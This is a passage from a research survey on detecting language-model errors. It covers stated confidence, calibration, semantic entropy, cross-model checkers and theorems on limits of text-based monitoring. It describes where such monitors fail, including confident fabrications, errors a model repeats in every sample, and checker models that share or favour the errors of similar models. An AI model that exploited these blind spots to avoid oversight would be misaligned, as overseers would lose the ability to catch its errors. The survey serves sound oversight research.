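| Percentage with one guess | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Percentages with four guesses | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Words, converted with the survey | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The model's stated confidence was better calibrated in every case, and asking for four guesses helped most on the harder sets. Asking the model to reason step by step before giving its confidence did not help.

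The gain was mostly in calibration. For Claude 1 and Llama 2, a stated percentage was worse than the ten samples for choosing which questions to answer. On trivia, using the percentage instead lowered the area under the accuracy-coverage curve from 0.92 to 0.84 for Claude 1 and from 0.87 to 0.79 for Llama 2. An operator deciding which answers to check would have done better with the samples.

### Frontier models in 2026

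ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for *Confidence Bench* and kept them private, so that no developer could train on them. Some questions involve following an object through a physical scene, and some are calculations in which one rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong option. Others ask for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something that only a witness could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

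A model that guessed at random and always reported 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better), and five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, despite getting only 70.5% of the questions right. The volunteer would have scored 0.208 by reporting 70.5% every time, so knowing which answers were doubtful halved the score. By the same comparison, Gemini's confidence reports improved its score by only a little over a quarter.

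Size may not be the only reason the larger models did better. Their post-training may also differ, and developers do not publish the models' sizes. Extra computation while answering improved GPT-5's score from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, without any change in parameters. The score did not improve further at the high setting, where it was 0.121.

However, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. On the unknowable questions, models tended to report 25% confidence, the figure the prompt gave for a blind guess, but they were right more often than that.

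Calibration is much worse on questions without answer options. Wu and colleagues used medical exam questions with options, problems from a mathematics competition, and SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. Across the twelve models, the calibration error ranged from 0.03 to 0.14 on the medical questions and from 0.49 to 0.84 on SimpleQA.

The table below shows how SimpleQA results change with model size in two families. The third column is average confidence, calculated as accuracy plus calibration error, which holds if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. The last two columns compare the area under the curve of error rate against coverage with the area for a random ranking, which equals the model's error rate.

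| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence | Area (lower is better) | Area for a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 11% | 0.83 | 94% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Mistral Medium | 20% | 0.69 | 89% | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Mistral Large | 29% | 0.64 | 93% | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0.84 | 93% | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 0.71 | 92% | 0.76 | 0.79 |

All five models report about 90% confidence on questions they mostly get wrong, so the larger ones are better calibrated only because they know more of the answers. In the Grok family, the smaller model ranked its answers better. Grok-3 Mini had an area of 0.71, compared with 0.80 for random ranking (lower is better), while Grok-3 had 0.65, compared with 0.67. The areas have margins of error of 0.03 to 0.04, so only Mistral Medium's ranking is clearly better than random.

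Asking for three guesses helped every model that Wu and colleagues tried it on. Llama 3.3 70B improved from −2.97 to −0.25 on their decision score, where always abstaining earns zero. The method barely changed how the answers ranked by confidence, so it made the numbers less extreme without identifying more errors. Recalibrating with labelled questions brought scores to about zero, so a user who relied on the confidence would no longer lose points, but would gain almost nothing over never accepting an answer.

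Easier questions gave much better results. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. After they dropped one disputed question, the models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Sonnet. But DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so moving a single error from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower the AUROC by about 0.11 or more.

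Meyer and colleagues also kept each answer fixed and asked about it again in equivalent words. One prompt asked for the probability that the answer was right, and another for the probability that it was wrong. Confidence moved by an average of 0.04 to 0.08 from the original self-evaluation, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, so the wording would have changed an operator's decision about whether to release them at that threshold. Some of the change in Sonnet's replies may be random variation, because its interface did not let the researchers set the temperature.

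### Whether larger models rank their errors better

The clearest evidence on the effect of size comes from a comparison within one model family. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 on school science questions and TruthfulQA, both in multiple-choice form.

| Qwen2.5 parameters | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
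| Accuracy, science | 34% | 67% | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| AUROC, science | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| AUROC, TruthfulQA | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The two smallest models' stated confidence did not help identify their wrong answers. With each further increase in size, confidence became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones on both tests. The 14-billion-parameter model's result on science is clearly above chance, even with only about 100 errors. This is direct evidence that stated confidence becomes more reliable with size, though the signal is still weak at the largest size tested.

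The other families don't show the same trend. Llama's AUROC on the science questions stayed at about 0.53 from 1 to 8 billion parameters. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters got 89% of the science questions right, but its AUROC was 0.51. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.49 for the 1-billion-parameter version.

Recalibration can't supply this missing information. Gemma 3 1B was right on 26% of the science questions and had a calibration error of 0.69. Fitting a temperature reduced the error only to 0.26, because a temperature can pull a high confidence towards 50% but never below it. A method that can also shift every value downwards reduced the error to 0.03. The AUROC was still 0.52, because neither method changes how the answers rank by confidence.

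The paper also used 200 labelled questions per task to look for a confidence threshold that would keep the error rate below 20%, with a 95% guarantee. It found one for only three of 22 combinations of model and task, all involving the two largest Qwen models. On science, the threshold for the 14-billion-parameter model let through 99.8% of answers, so the model met the target because it was accurate, with almost no filtering by confidence. Confidence was useful on TruthfulQA, where the threshold let through 44% of answers and cut the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%.

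*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) extended the comparison to 33 models, most of them much larger, on 1,500 MMLU questions. AUROC ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. Size made a modest difference within a generation. GPT-5.4 nano scored 0.58, and the mini and full versions both scored 0.65. The two gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, scored 0.79 and 0.80. The difference between generations could be much greater. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.57, while Gemma 4 31B, which is only slightly larger, scored 0.77.

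The gpt-oss result also shows how easily a study that depends on text can go wrong. The larger model gave no readable number in 980 of its 1,500 replies, and Cacioli's software recorded each of these as 50%. In the first version of the paper, Cacioli therefore reported an AUROC of 0.53 and inferred that training mattered more than scale, but withdrew that inference after removing the invented values.

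A newer model can have a higher AUROC because it reports lower confidence in the errors it still makes, or because it makes fewer confident errors. To separate these explanations, Cacioli looked at questions that the older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Confident errors became rarer between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, but those that remained were almost as hard to detect from the model's confidence. Gemma 4 correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 had confidently answered wrongly. On the rest, its confidence was only 2.7 percentage points lower than Gemma 3's, and its 32 new errors had an average confidence of 91%.

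On questions that both Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 got wrong, confidence fell from 89% in the older model to 81% in the newer one, which Cacioli reads as better monitoring. But confidence fell by the same amount on questions that Opus 4.1 got wrong and Opus 4.5 got right. Opus 4.5 seems to have become less confident about questions that were difficult for Opus 4.1, whether or not it now answers them correctly. This still helps an operator, because the model makes more errors on difficult questions.

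How well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones also depends on the subject. Across the 33 models, the average AUROC was highest on applied and professional questions, at 0.75, and lowest on formal reasoning and natural science, at about 0.66. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.89 on applied questions and 0.49 on science, so its overall score of 0.71 is a poor guide to either subject.

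### Confidence at the moment of an error

Developers of agents sometimes have a model report its confidence after every step, so that the software can go back to an earlier step when confidence drops. Theron (2026) tested whether reported confidence does drop in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*. Four open models solved school and competition mathematics problems in numbered steps. After each step, they wrote how confident they were that the step was right and that everything so far was right.

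Theron kept problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, and had Claude Opus 5.5 find the first wrong step in each failed solution, which gave 2,017 errors. Claude saw the correct solution but not the confidence reports. In a check of 30 solutions, it picked the same step as a human in 28.

| Model | Errors | Confidence so far, at the first error | Drops of 10 points or more | AUROC |
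|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 489 | 95.1% | 1.6% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 701 | 97.2% | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 761 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.53 |
| Phi-4, 14.7B | 66 | 99.9% | 0% | 0.50 |

The models' average confidence at the first error was between 95% and 99.9%, close to that in solutions without errors. The AUROC compares only steps at the same position, because later steps are more likely to come after a mistake. Without that restriction, the step number alone gave an AUROC of about 0.7, so a monitor that counted steps would have done better than one that used the models' confidence.

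The reports were also inconsistent with each other. If a model is 95% sure of each of five steps, given that the earlier ones are right, it should be 77% sure of all five. Instead, the models mostly repeated their confidence in the latest step. Qwen's confidence in the whole solution was 9 points higher than its confidence in the separate steps implied.

The stated confidence of Phi-4, the largest model, was the least informative, but this is not evidence that size makes the problem worse. Phi-4 solved most of the problems reliably, which left only 25 problems and 66 errors to study. It also comes from a different developer, so its training may explain why it nearly always wrote 100%. Theron did not test any frontier models or compare two sizes from the same family.

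The models did respond to doubt when someone else supplied it. Theron cut solutions off at the incorrect step, inserted a confidence of either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. With the lower number, Phi-4 reached the right answer in 24.5% of continuations instead of 2%, and Llama in 21% instead of 11%. Inserting doubt after a correct step lowered Phi-4's success from 94% to 76%. The stated confidence affects the text that follows, even though the models rarely write a low number when it would help.

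### A study in which confidence pointed the wrong way

Confidence that is higher when a model is wrong would mislead users, which is worse than near-chance confidence that tells them nothing. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report that "models report highest confidence precisely when they are fabricating". They asked OLMo-3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B questions such as "How confident are you in this answer?" and found AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.36. Given one right answer and one wrong one, a user who trusted the more confident answer would have picked the wrong one about two times in three.

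They used five types of question:

- **Control** questions ask for common facts, such as the capital of France.
- **Wombat** questions concern facts that are true but sound false, such as wombats producing cube-shaped droppings.
- **Glavinsky** questions refer to plausible things that do not exist, such as a syndrome with an invented name.
- **Westphalia** questions involve obvious inventions, such as treaties that nobody ever signed.
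- **Private or future** questions have answers that the model cannot know, such as what is in the next room.

The models' confidence was moderate on facts they knew, lower on private or future matters, and highest on the plausible inventions. Mason and Anand attribute this to training for fluent text, because an invention can read smoothly, while an obscure fact requires particular details and the models state it with more hesitation.

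Their evidence for this explanation is mixed. In one example, a plausible fabricated answer has high token entropy and a known fact has low entropy, but elsewhere they describe fabricated answers as having the lower entropy. For self-reports, they give only the range of AUROCs, without each model's results or an explanation of how they turned the replies into scores.

### Two impossibility theorems

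Mason and Anand argue that the problem comes from monitoring text at all, and that no larger model or change in training can solve it. They support this with two theorems, which they partly checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

The representational theorem concerns a question such as what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In world A, the study exists. In world B, there is no such study or researcher. Mason and Anand call a model honest, with a margin $\varepsilon$, if it gives the right answer with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ when there is one, and abstains with at least that probability when there isn't. The proof has five steps:

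1. The model receives only the question $q$, so it gives each possible reply the same probability in both worlds.
2. Honesty in world A requires $P(\text{right answer}\mid q)\ge 1-\varepsilon$.
3. Honesty in world B requires $P(\text{abstain}\mid q)\ge 1-\varepsilon$.
4. An answer and an abstention are different replies, so their probabilities must add up to at least $2(1-\varepsilon)$.
5. If $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, this sum is greater than 1, which is impossible.

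With a margin of 10%, for example, the model would have to answer 90% of the time and abstain 90% of the time.

The proof is valid, but it requires one fixed model to be honest in two different worlds. A real model is trained on text from its own world. If Dr Yamamoto's study exists and other papers discuss it, the training data and the model's parameters differ from what they would have been otherwise. The theorem applies better to facts that change after training, because those changes don't affect the parameters.

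The proof also doesn't depend on what information a monitor receives. Mason and Anand recommend giving monitors the entropy of each token, but a fixed model given the same question computes the same entropies in both worlds. If the theorem ruled out monitoring through text, it would rule out monitoring through entropies for the same reason.

The learnability theorem allows the model to look things up, so that it can receive different documents in the two worlds. It asks whether training could teach the model to use them honestly. A supervisor rewards the model's replies but can only afford checks up to a certain cost. The argument runs as follows:

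1. The model gives a plausible reply that would cost too much to check in either world.
2. The supervisor therefore sees the same question, the same reply and no verdict in both.
3. The reward depends only on what the supervisor sees, so it is the same in both.
4. The training update depends on the reward, so it is also the same.
5. Training therefore gives the model no reason to make the reply in world A, where it may be right, and abstain in world B.

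The difficulty is real, because training can't directly correct an error that nobody detects. But this argument treats each reply as if the model learned about it separately. Using only cases that are easy to check, a supervisor could reward the model for citing studies that are in the retrieved documents and for abstaining when they are missing. The model could then apply the same rule to a case that is hard to check. The Lean proof establishes that the updates are identical, but Mason and Anand acknowledge that the conclusion about what a model can learn follows only informally.

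They extend the argument to several judges in a row. If each judge sees only the previous judge's verdict, later judges can't recover information that an earlier one lost. As Mason and Anand note, this doesn't apply when a judge reads the original answer. A judge can also use its own knowledge, which is how the judge in *Pinocchio* could usually pick the right reply from text alone.

Both theorems are about guaranteed honesty, while monitors work by ranking answers well on average. Suppose a monitor ranks 99% of errors perfectly and the other 1% no better than chance, because they look exactly like right answers. This monitor offers no guarantee, but its AUROC is 0.995.

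Mason and Anand's results show that text carries information about errors. Across 200 questions and four models, reply length predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.63, and other text features reached at most 0.70. Without checks, 75.8% of the replies were acceptable. Checking 30% of them raised this to 87.6% when they were chosen by length and 90.2% when they were chosen by token entropy, compared with about 83% expected from a random choice. Even the inverted self-reports would be useful to a monitor designed to account for the inversion. Flagging the most confident answers instead of the least confident would turn AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36 into 0.64 to 0.72.

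The theorems also don't support the claim that monitoring gets worse as models grow, because a limit that is the same at every size can't explain a change with size. All four models in the self-report experiment had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Mason and Anand tested models with up to 671 billion parameters, but only for token entropy, which separated answerable from unanswerable questions in all of them.

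### Why the result was inverted

The models' small size alone can't explain the inversion. Cacioli's trivia test of seven models included the same versions of Llama and Mistral, and every model's AUROC was above 0.5, from 0.53 to 0.68. The difference in results must come mainly from the questions, the prompt or the scoring.

The most likely cause is the choice of questions. In ordinary trivia, right answers usually sound more plausible than wrong ones. Mason and Anand's set includes true facts that sound false and made-up claims that sound true. If a model's stated confidence depends partly on how plausible an answer sounds, it will be somewhat informative on trivia and misleading on this set. The inversion would then be a danger for anyone whose users ask about things that don't exist.

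The scoring may also contribute. The right response to a question with no answer is to abstain, so a model that writes "I don't know" and reports low confidence has behaved well. But a simple score counts this as a correct response with low confidence, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5. Mason and Anand don't say how they handled such cases.

The prompt probably mattered too. For an AUROC to be as low as 0.36, at least 28% of the right answers must have less than the model's maximum confidence, and for 0.28, at least 44% must. In Cacioli's test, only about 8% of all replies reported confidence below 95%. Mason and Anand's models therefore seem to have used a wider range of confidence levels. Either the wording of their prompt or their unusual questions could have caused this.

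Asking the same models both sets of questions with the same prompt would separate these causes, if researchers also scored abstentions separately and reported the AUROC for ordinary facts on its own. Repeating the test on models of several different sizes from one family would then show whether larger models are less easily misled by plausible fabrications.

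## Comparing several answers to the same question

A model that reports 95% confidence in every answer may still change its answer when asked again. Comparing its answers therefore catches errors it makes when it is uncertain, but misses errors it makes every time. Larger models make far fewer errors of the first kind but almost as many of the second. Post-training seems to affect the repeated errors more than size does.

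### From ten answers to one number

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. **Sample.** The monitor puts the question to the model several times at a temperature above zero, so that the replies can differ. Ten samples is a common choice.
2. **Group by meaning.** A second model compares the answers in pairs and puts two together if each implies the other. "She was born in Paris" implies "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so these go in different groups.
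3. **Compute the entropy.** If $p_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$, the entropy over groups is

$$H=-\sum_g p_g\ln p_g$$

Suppose ten answers split by meaning into groups of seven, two and one. The groups add 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 to the entropy, for a total of 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The entropy would reach its maximum of 2.30 if all ten answers had different meanings, and would be 0 if they were identical, even if all ten were wrong.

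Some researchers instead use the share of answers in the largest group, which is 70% in this example. Unlike entropy, this share can be compared directly with accuracy to check how well calibrated it is.

### Semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and ConFactCheck

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced this measure in 2023 as semantic entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues brought it to a wider audience in *Nature* in 2024. Grouping answers by meaning keeps differences in wording from being counted as uncertainty, but it doesn't help when a question has many right answers with different meanings. For example, a model asked to name any prime number could give ten different correct answers and get the highest entropy possible for ten answers.

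SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks a text that the model has already written. It samples more replies to the same prompt and compares them with the original, on the assumption that the samples will differ where the original is fabricated.

ConFactCheck, the detector in *Consistency Is the Key*, checks each fact in an answer separately. Suppose a model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. ConFactCheck picks out the names and dates, writes a question for each, and has a model answer them. If the new answer gives 2022 instead of 2006, ConFactCheck flags 2006. It also flags a fact that the model repeats with low token probabilities.

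The paper compares ConFactCheck with SelfCheckGPT on four datasets and two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best version of SelfCheckGPT had the higher AUC-PR in four of the eight comparisons, ConFactCheck in three, and they tied in one. ConFactCheck needed about four calls to the model per answer, while SelfCheckGPT needed 20. However, ConFactCheck can flag a correct answer because of an error in an added detail, as it did when a model gave a correct answer about a White House office building but included a wrong construction date.

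A monitor can also use follow-up questions without checking the answers for contradictions. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* trains a simple predictor on the probabilities of a model's replies to such questions. The predictor could outperform similar ones trained on the model's internal activations.

### Newer comparisons, and results by size

Agreement between answers has no clear advantage on recent models over signals that need less computation. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Semantic entropy from ten samples had an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.75 for the confidence a model stated in a single reply. Semantic entropy had a slightly larger area under the accuracy-coverage curve, at 0.90 against 0.88, but took about ten times the computation.

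Meyer and colleagues found a larger gap on their trivia questions. Agreement with three further samples had an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 5, well below the AUROC of the models' stated confidence. With three samples, the score can take just four values, so many answers tie. More samples would break some of these ties, but all three samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

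Pandey and colleagues included two sizes from each of two model families. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy.

| Test | gpt-oss 20B | gpt-oss 120B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

There is no trend with size here. The larger gpt-oss model does worse on two tests and much better on the third, and the larger Qwen3 model clearly differs from the smaller one only on MMLU-Pro. Each figure comes from 180 to 300 questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

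ConFactCheck's scores on Phi-3 stayed flat as the models grew, but the larger models mostly made fewer errors, which lowers the score expected from guessing. On two of the three question sets, its margin over guessing grew from about 0.05 at 3.8 billion parameters to between 0.12 and 0.17 at 7 and 13 billion. On the third, the margin stayed at about 0.15. Subtracting the chance level is a rough correction, but the result suggests that this kind of check worked better on the larger models.

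### Errors that a model repeats

Comparing answers could still become less reliable as models grow, in a way that these averages don't show. A small model that has half-learned a fact gives inconsistent answers, which reveal the error. If a false statement is common in the training text, a larger model may learn it firmly and repeat it in every sample, so that the entropy is zero, as it would be for a well-known truth.

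In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted consistent and inconsistent errors in nine instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5 and called the error consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original, and inconsistent otherwise. On trivia and school science questions, the number of inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

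They then tested several detectors on each kind of error separately, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the models and the two sets of questions.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

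Semantic entropy cannot flag consistent errors, because their entropy is about zero and no correct answer can score lower. The other two rows are more informative because their signals don't use repeated samples. Token probabilities also lose most of their value on consistent errors, while P(True) keeps some.

The number of consistent errors depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 80% of the time and the right one 20% of the time at temperature 1. All 15 further samples would repeat the error in about 4% of trials. At temperature 0.5, the model would give the wrong answer 94% of the time, and all 15 samples would repeat it in about 40% of trials. Some of the consistent errors in this study would therefore have shown up as disagreement if the researchers had sampled at a higher temperature.

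The number of consistent errors can also hold steady or rise without agreement becoming a worse guide to correctness. Suppose a small model answers 300 of 1,000 questions consistently and gets 98% of those right, which leaves 6 consistent errors. If a larger model answers 800 consistently and also gets 98% of those right, it makes 16. Consistent errors have nearly tripled and probably make up a larger share of all errors, but a user who sees ten identical replies can trust them as much as before, because 2% of such answers are wrong for both models.

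### When agreement matches accuracy

When pretrained models give short answers, the proportion of samples that agree on an answer is usually close to the probability that the answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and found this match at every model size they tested, whereas earlier studies had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size.

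They attribute the match to a model's ability to predict its own answers before it starts writing. To test this, they gave pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters a little extra training to make such predictions on school mathematics problems. A model's original answers had been well calibrated where it learned this easily and poorly calibrated where it struggled, which was mainly when the answer came after written reasoning.

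Pretrained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on mathematics. On the easier problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often led by only a small margin because many individual attempts were wrong. A monitor that used the level of agreement as its confidence would send many right answers for checking, which wastes effort but is safer than overconfidence.

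These results make it unlikely that size alone causes a high rate of error among unanimous answers. A pretrained model that was often wrong when all its samples agreed would be badly calibrated, and Nakkiran and colleagues rarely found bad calibration in pretrained models' short answers. They expect exceptions on questions chosen for common misconceptions, where the training text is misleading. Post-training is a more likely general cause, because it can make a model always give an answer that it previously gave only most of the time.

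Post-trained models can be wrong very often even when their repeated answers to a question agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 people on a graduate course, who drew 50 answers to each question from three versions of GPT-4.1. The table shows the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The figures for the nano version come from a separate comparison on largely the same questions.

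| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with the majority answer | 76% | 82% | 89% |
| Majority answer right | 40% | 52% | 48% |
| Results with at least 80% agreement | 50% | 62% | 77% |
| Share of those that were wrong | 50% | 36% | 48% |

High agreement among a model's answers became a more reliable sign of correctness from nano to mini, but a less reliable one from mini to the full model. The full model's answers agreed with each other more than mini's did, but they were not correct more often. When Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a fixed version of each model, accuracy was identical and the full model's answers again agreed more.

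Three Claude models showed a similar pattern on 48 questions. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, Haiku 4.5 was wrong on 43%, Sonnet 4.6 on 20% and Opus 4.7 on 36%. In both families, agreement was most reliable for the middle model, so neither family's results support a steady decline in reliability with size. Differences in post-training could also explain the pattern, and the Claude sample is small.

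Some of this agreement came from the position of an option rather than its content. When Ding reordered the options, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in only 35% of cases, and GPT-4.1 in 56%. Operators who use multiple-choice questions should therefore shuffle the options between samples, so that some repeated errors show up as disagreement.

Agreement also helps in deciding how many samples to draw. In a simulation on the same data, stopping once the answers had converged used about 20 samples per question instead of 50, with no increase in errors.

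### A second model as the checker

A different model may not repeat the first one's mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. They therefore had a second model read the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states. An operator could do the same when the first model is closed, because the second model needs only the first model's text.

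A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states detected the model's consistent errors on science questions with an AUROC of 0.83. A probe on a 3-billion-parameter checker scored 0.81, whether the checker was another Qwen model or a Llama. Probes on checkers with 70 to 72 billion parameters scored 0.87, again with little difference between families.

The concern is that capable models may increasingly fail on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score they call CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

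$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models pick the same option when each draws from its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is that chance for two unrelated models that have the same accuracies and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. The correction matters because accurate models often agree just by being right. Two unrelated models with 80% accuracy on four-option questions agree 65% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 75% of the time, their CAPA is 0.28.

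Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 open models on two broad multiple-choice tests. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. **More accurate models were more alike**, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty didn't seem to explain the trend.

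However, CAPA also rises when models put more probability on their preferred answers, even if those answers don't change. For example, a model might give 60% probability to its preferred option on two-option questions, with that option being right 60% of the time. Two copies of this model would have a CAPA of only 0.04, because random draws from them often differ. If post-training made the model choose its preferred option every time, CAPA would rise to 1. This effect could account for part of the trend, particularly among instruction-tuned models, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with alternative measures.

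*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports them with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. In data from two leaderboards, covering 349 and 71 models, more accurate models agreed more on their errors. With strong models, though, mistakes in the answer key can distort this measure. If 3% of a test's answer key is wrong and two models each score 95%, most of their shared "errors" may be questions that both answered correctly.

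The overlap was much higher in other tests than the 9.6% in Tan and colleagues' comparison. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with each Claude model on the 12 to 15 questions that both got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on 50% to 71% of those questions, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

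Much of the difference comes from what the studies count. Tan and colleagues used open questions, included cases where the second model was right, and counted an error as shared only if the second model repeated it consistently. The other two studies looked only at shared failures on multiple-choice questions, where every model may choose the same tempting wrong option. The lower figure is closer to what an operator needs to know about open questions, though it comes from a single pair of models.

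Similarity also biases a model acting as a judge. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Yet the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

### Shared errors when both models improve

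More similar mistakes don't necessarily mean more undetected ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose one model checks another, each accepts 30% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Then 13.2% of false claims get past both. If better versions each accept only 10% but the correlation rises to 0.5, that rate falls to 5.5%, yet the checker misses 55% of the first model's mistakes instead of 44%. The trend Goel and colleagues report is therefore compatible with fewer undetected errors overall, even if the checker catches a smaller share of the first model's mistakes.

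Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on fixed claims and read the models' verdicts from both probes and outputs. With one type of probe, choosing two models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An operator choosing a checker should therefore consider its accuracy on the task before considering who made it.

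They also devised a check that needs no labelled answers. The operator asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their outputs. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so its answers were consistent and the check missed the error.

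## Long answers, in which one error leads to the next

A long answer, such as a biography, can contain dozens of claims. The model predicts each part of the answer from the text before it, so an early error can affect everything that follows. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Kushal Chakrabarti argues that one error more readily leads to several in larger models, and that signals based on a model's own probabilities miss many of the later errors. This is the most direct recent argument that output-based monitoring gets worse as models grow. The measurements show errors following errors, but they don't show that larger models' errors are harder to detect.

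### How a false statement leads to others

Suppose a model writes that a scientist grew up in Vienna, when the right city is Prague. A biography that mentions a childhood in Vienna usually names a school there, so the model will probably name one too. This second error can have high token probabilities because it fits the first.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) presents three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with at least one false claim. In a separate check, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The 2024 version adds Llama 2 70B Chat, which identified 94%. A monitor can therefore catch many of these errors by asking about each claim in a new conversation, where the original mistake is no longer in the context.

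### Disagreement with a stronger model

Chakrabarti compares the monitored model with a stronger reference model, usually a larger one from the same family. If the monitored model gives token $x$ a probability of $p_M(x)$ and the reference gives it $p_O(x)$, their disagreement about that token is

$$\delta(x)=\ln p_M(x)-\ln p_O(x)$$

The next step is to average $\delta$ over the tokens that the monitored model might draw, weighted by their probabilities. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

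$$\mathbb{E}[\delta]=\sum_x p_M(x)\ln\frac{p_M(x)}{p_O(x)}=\mathrm{KL}(p_M\,\|\,p_O)$$

The average square of any quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]=\mathrm{KL}(p_M\,\|\,p_O)^2+\mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

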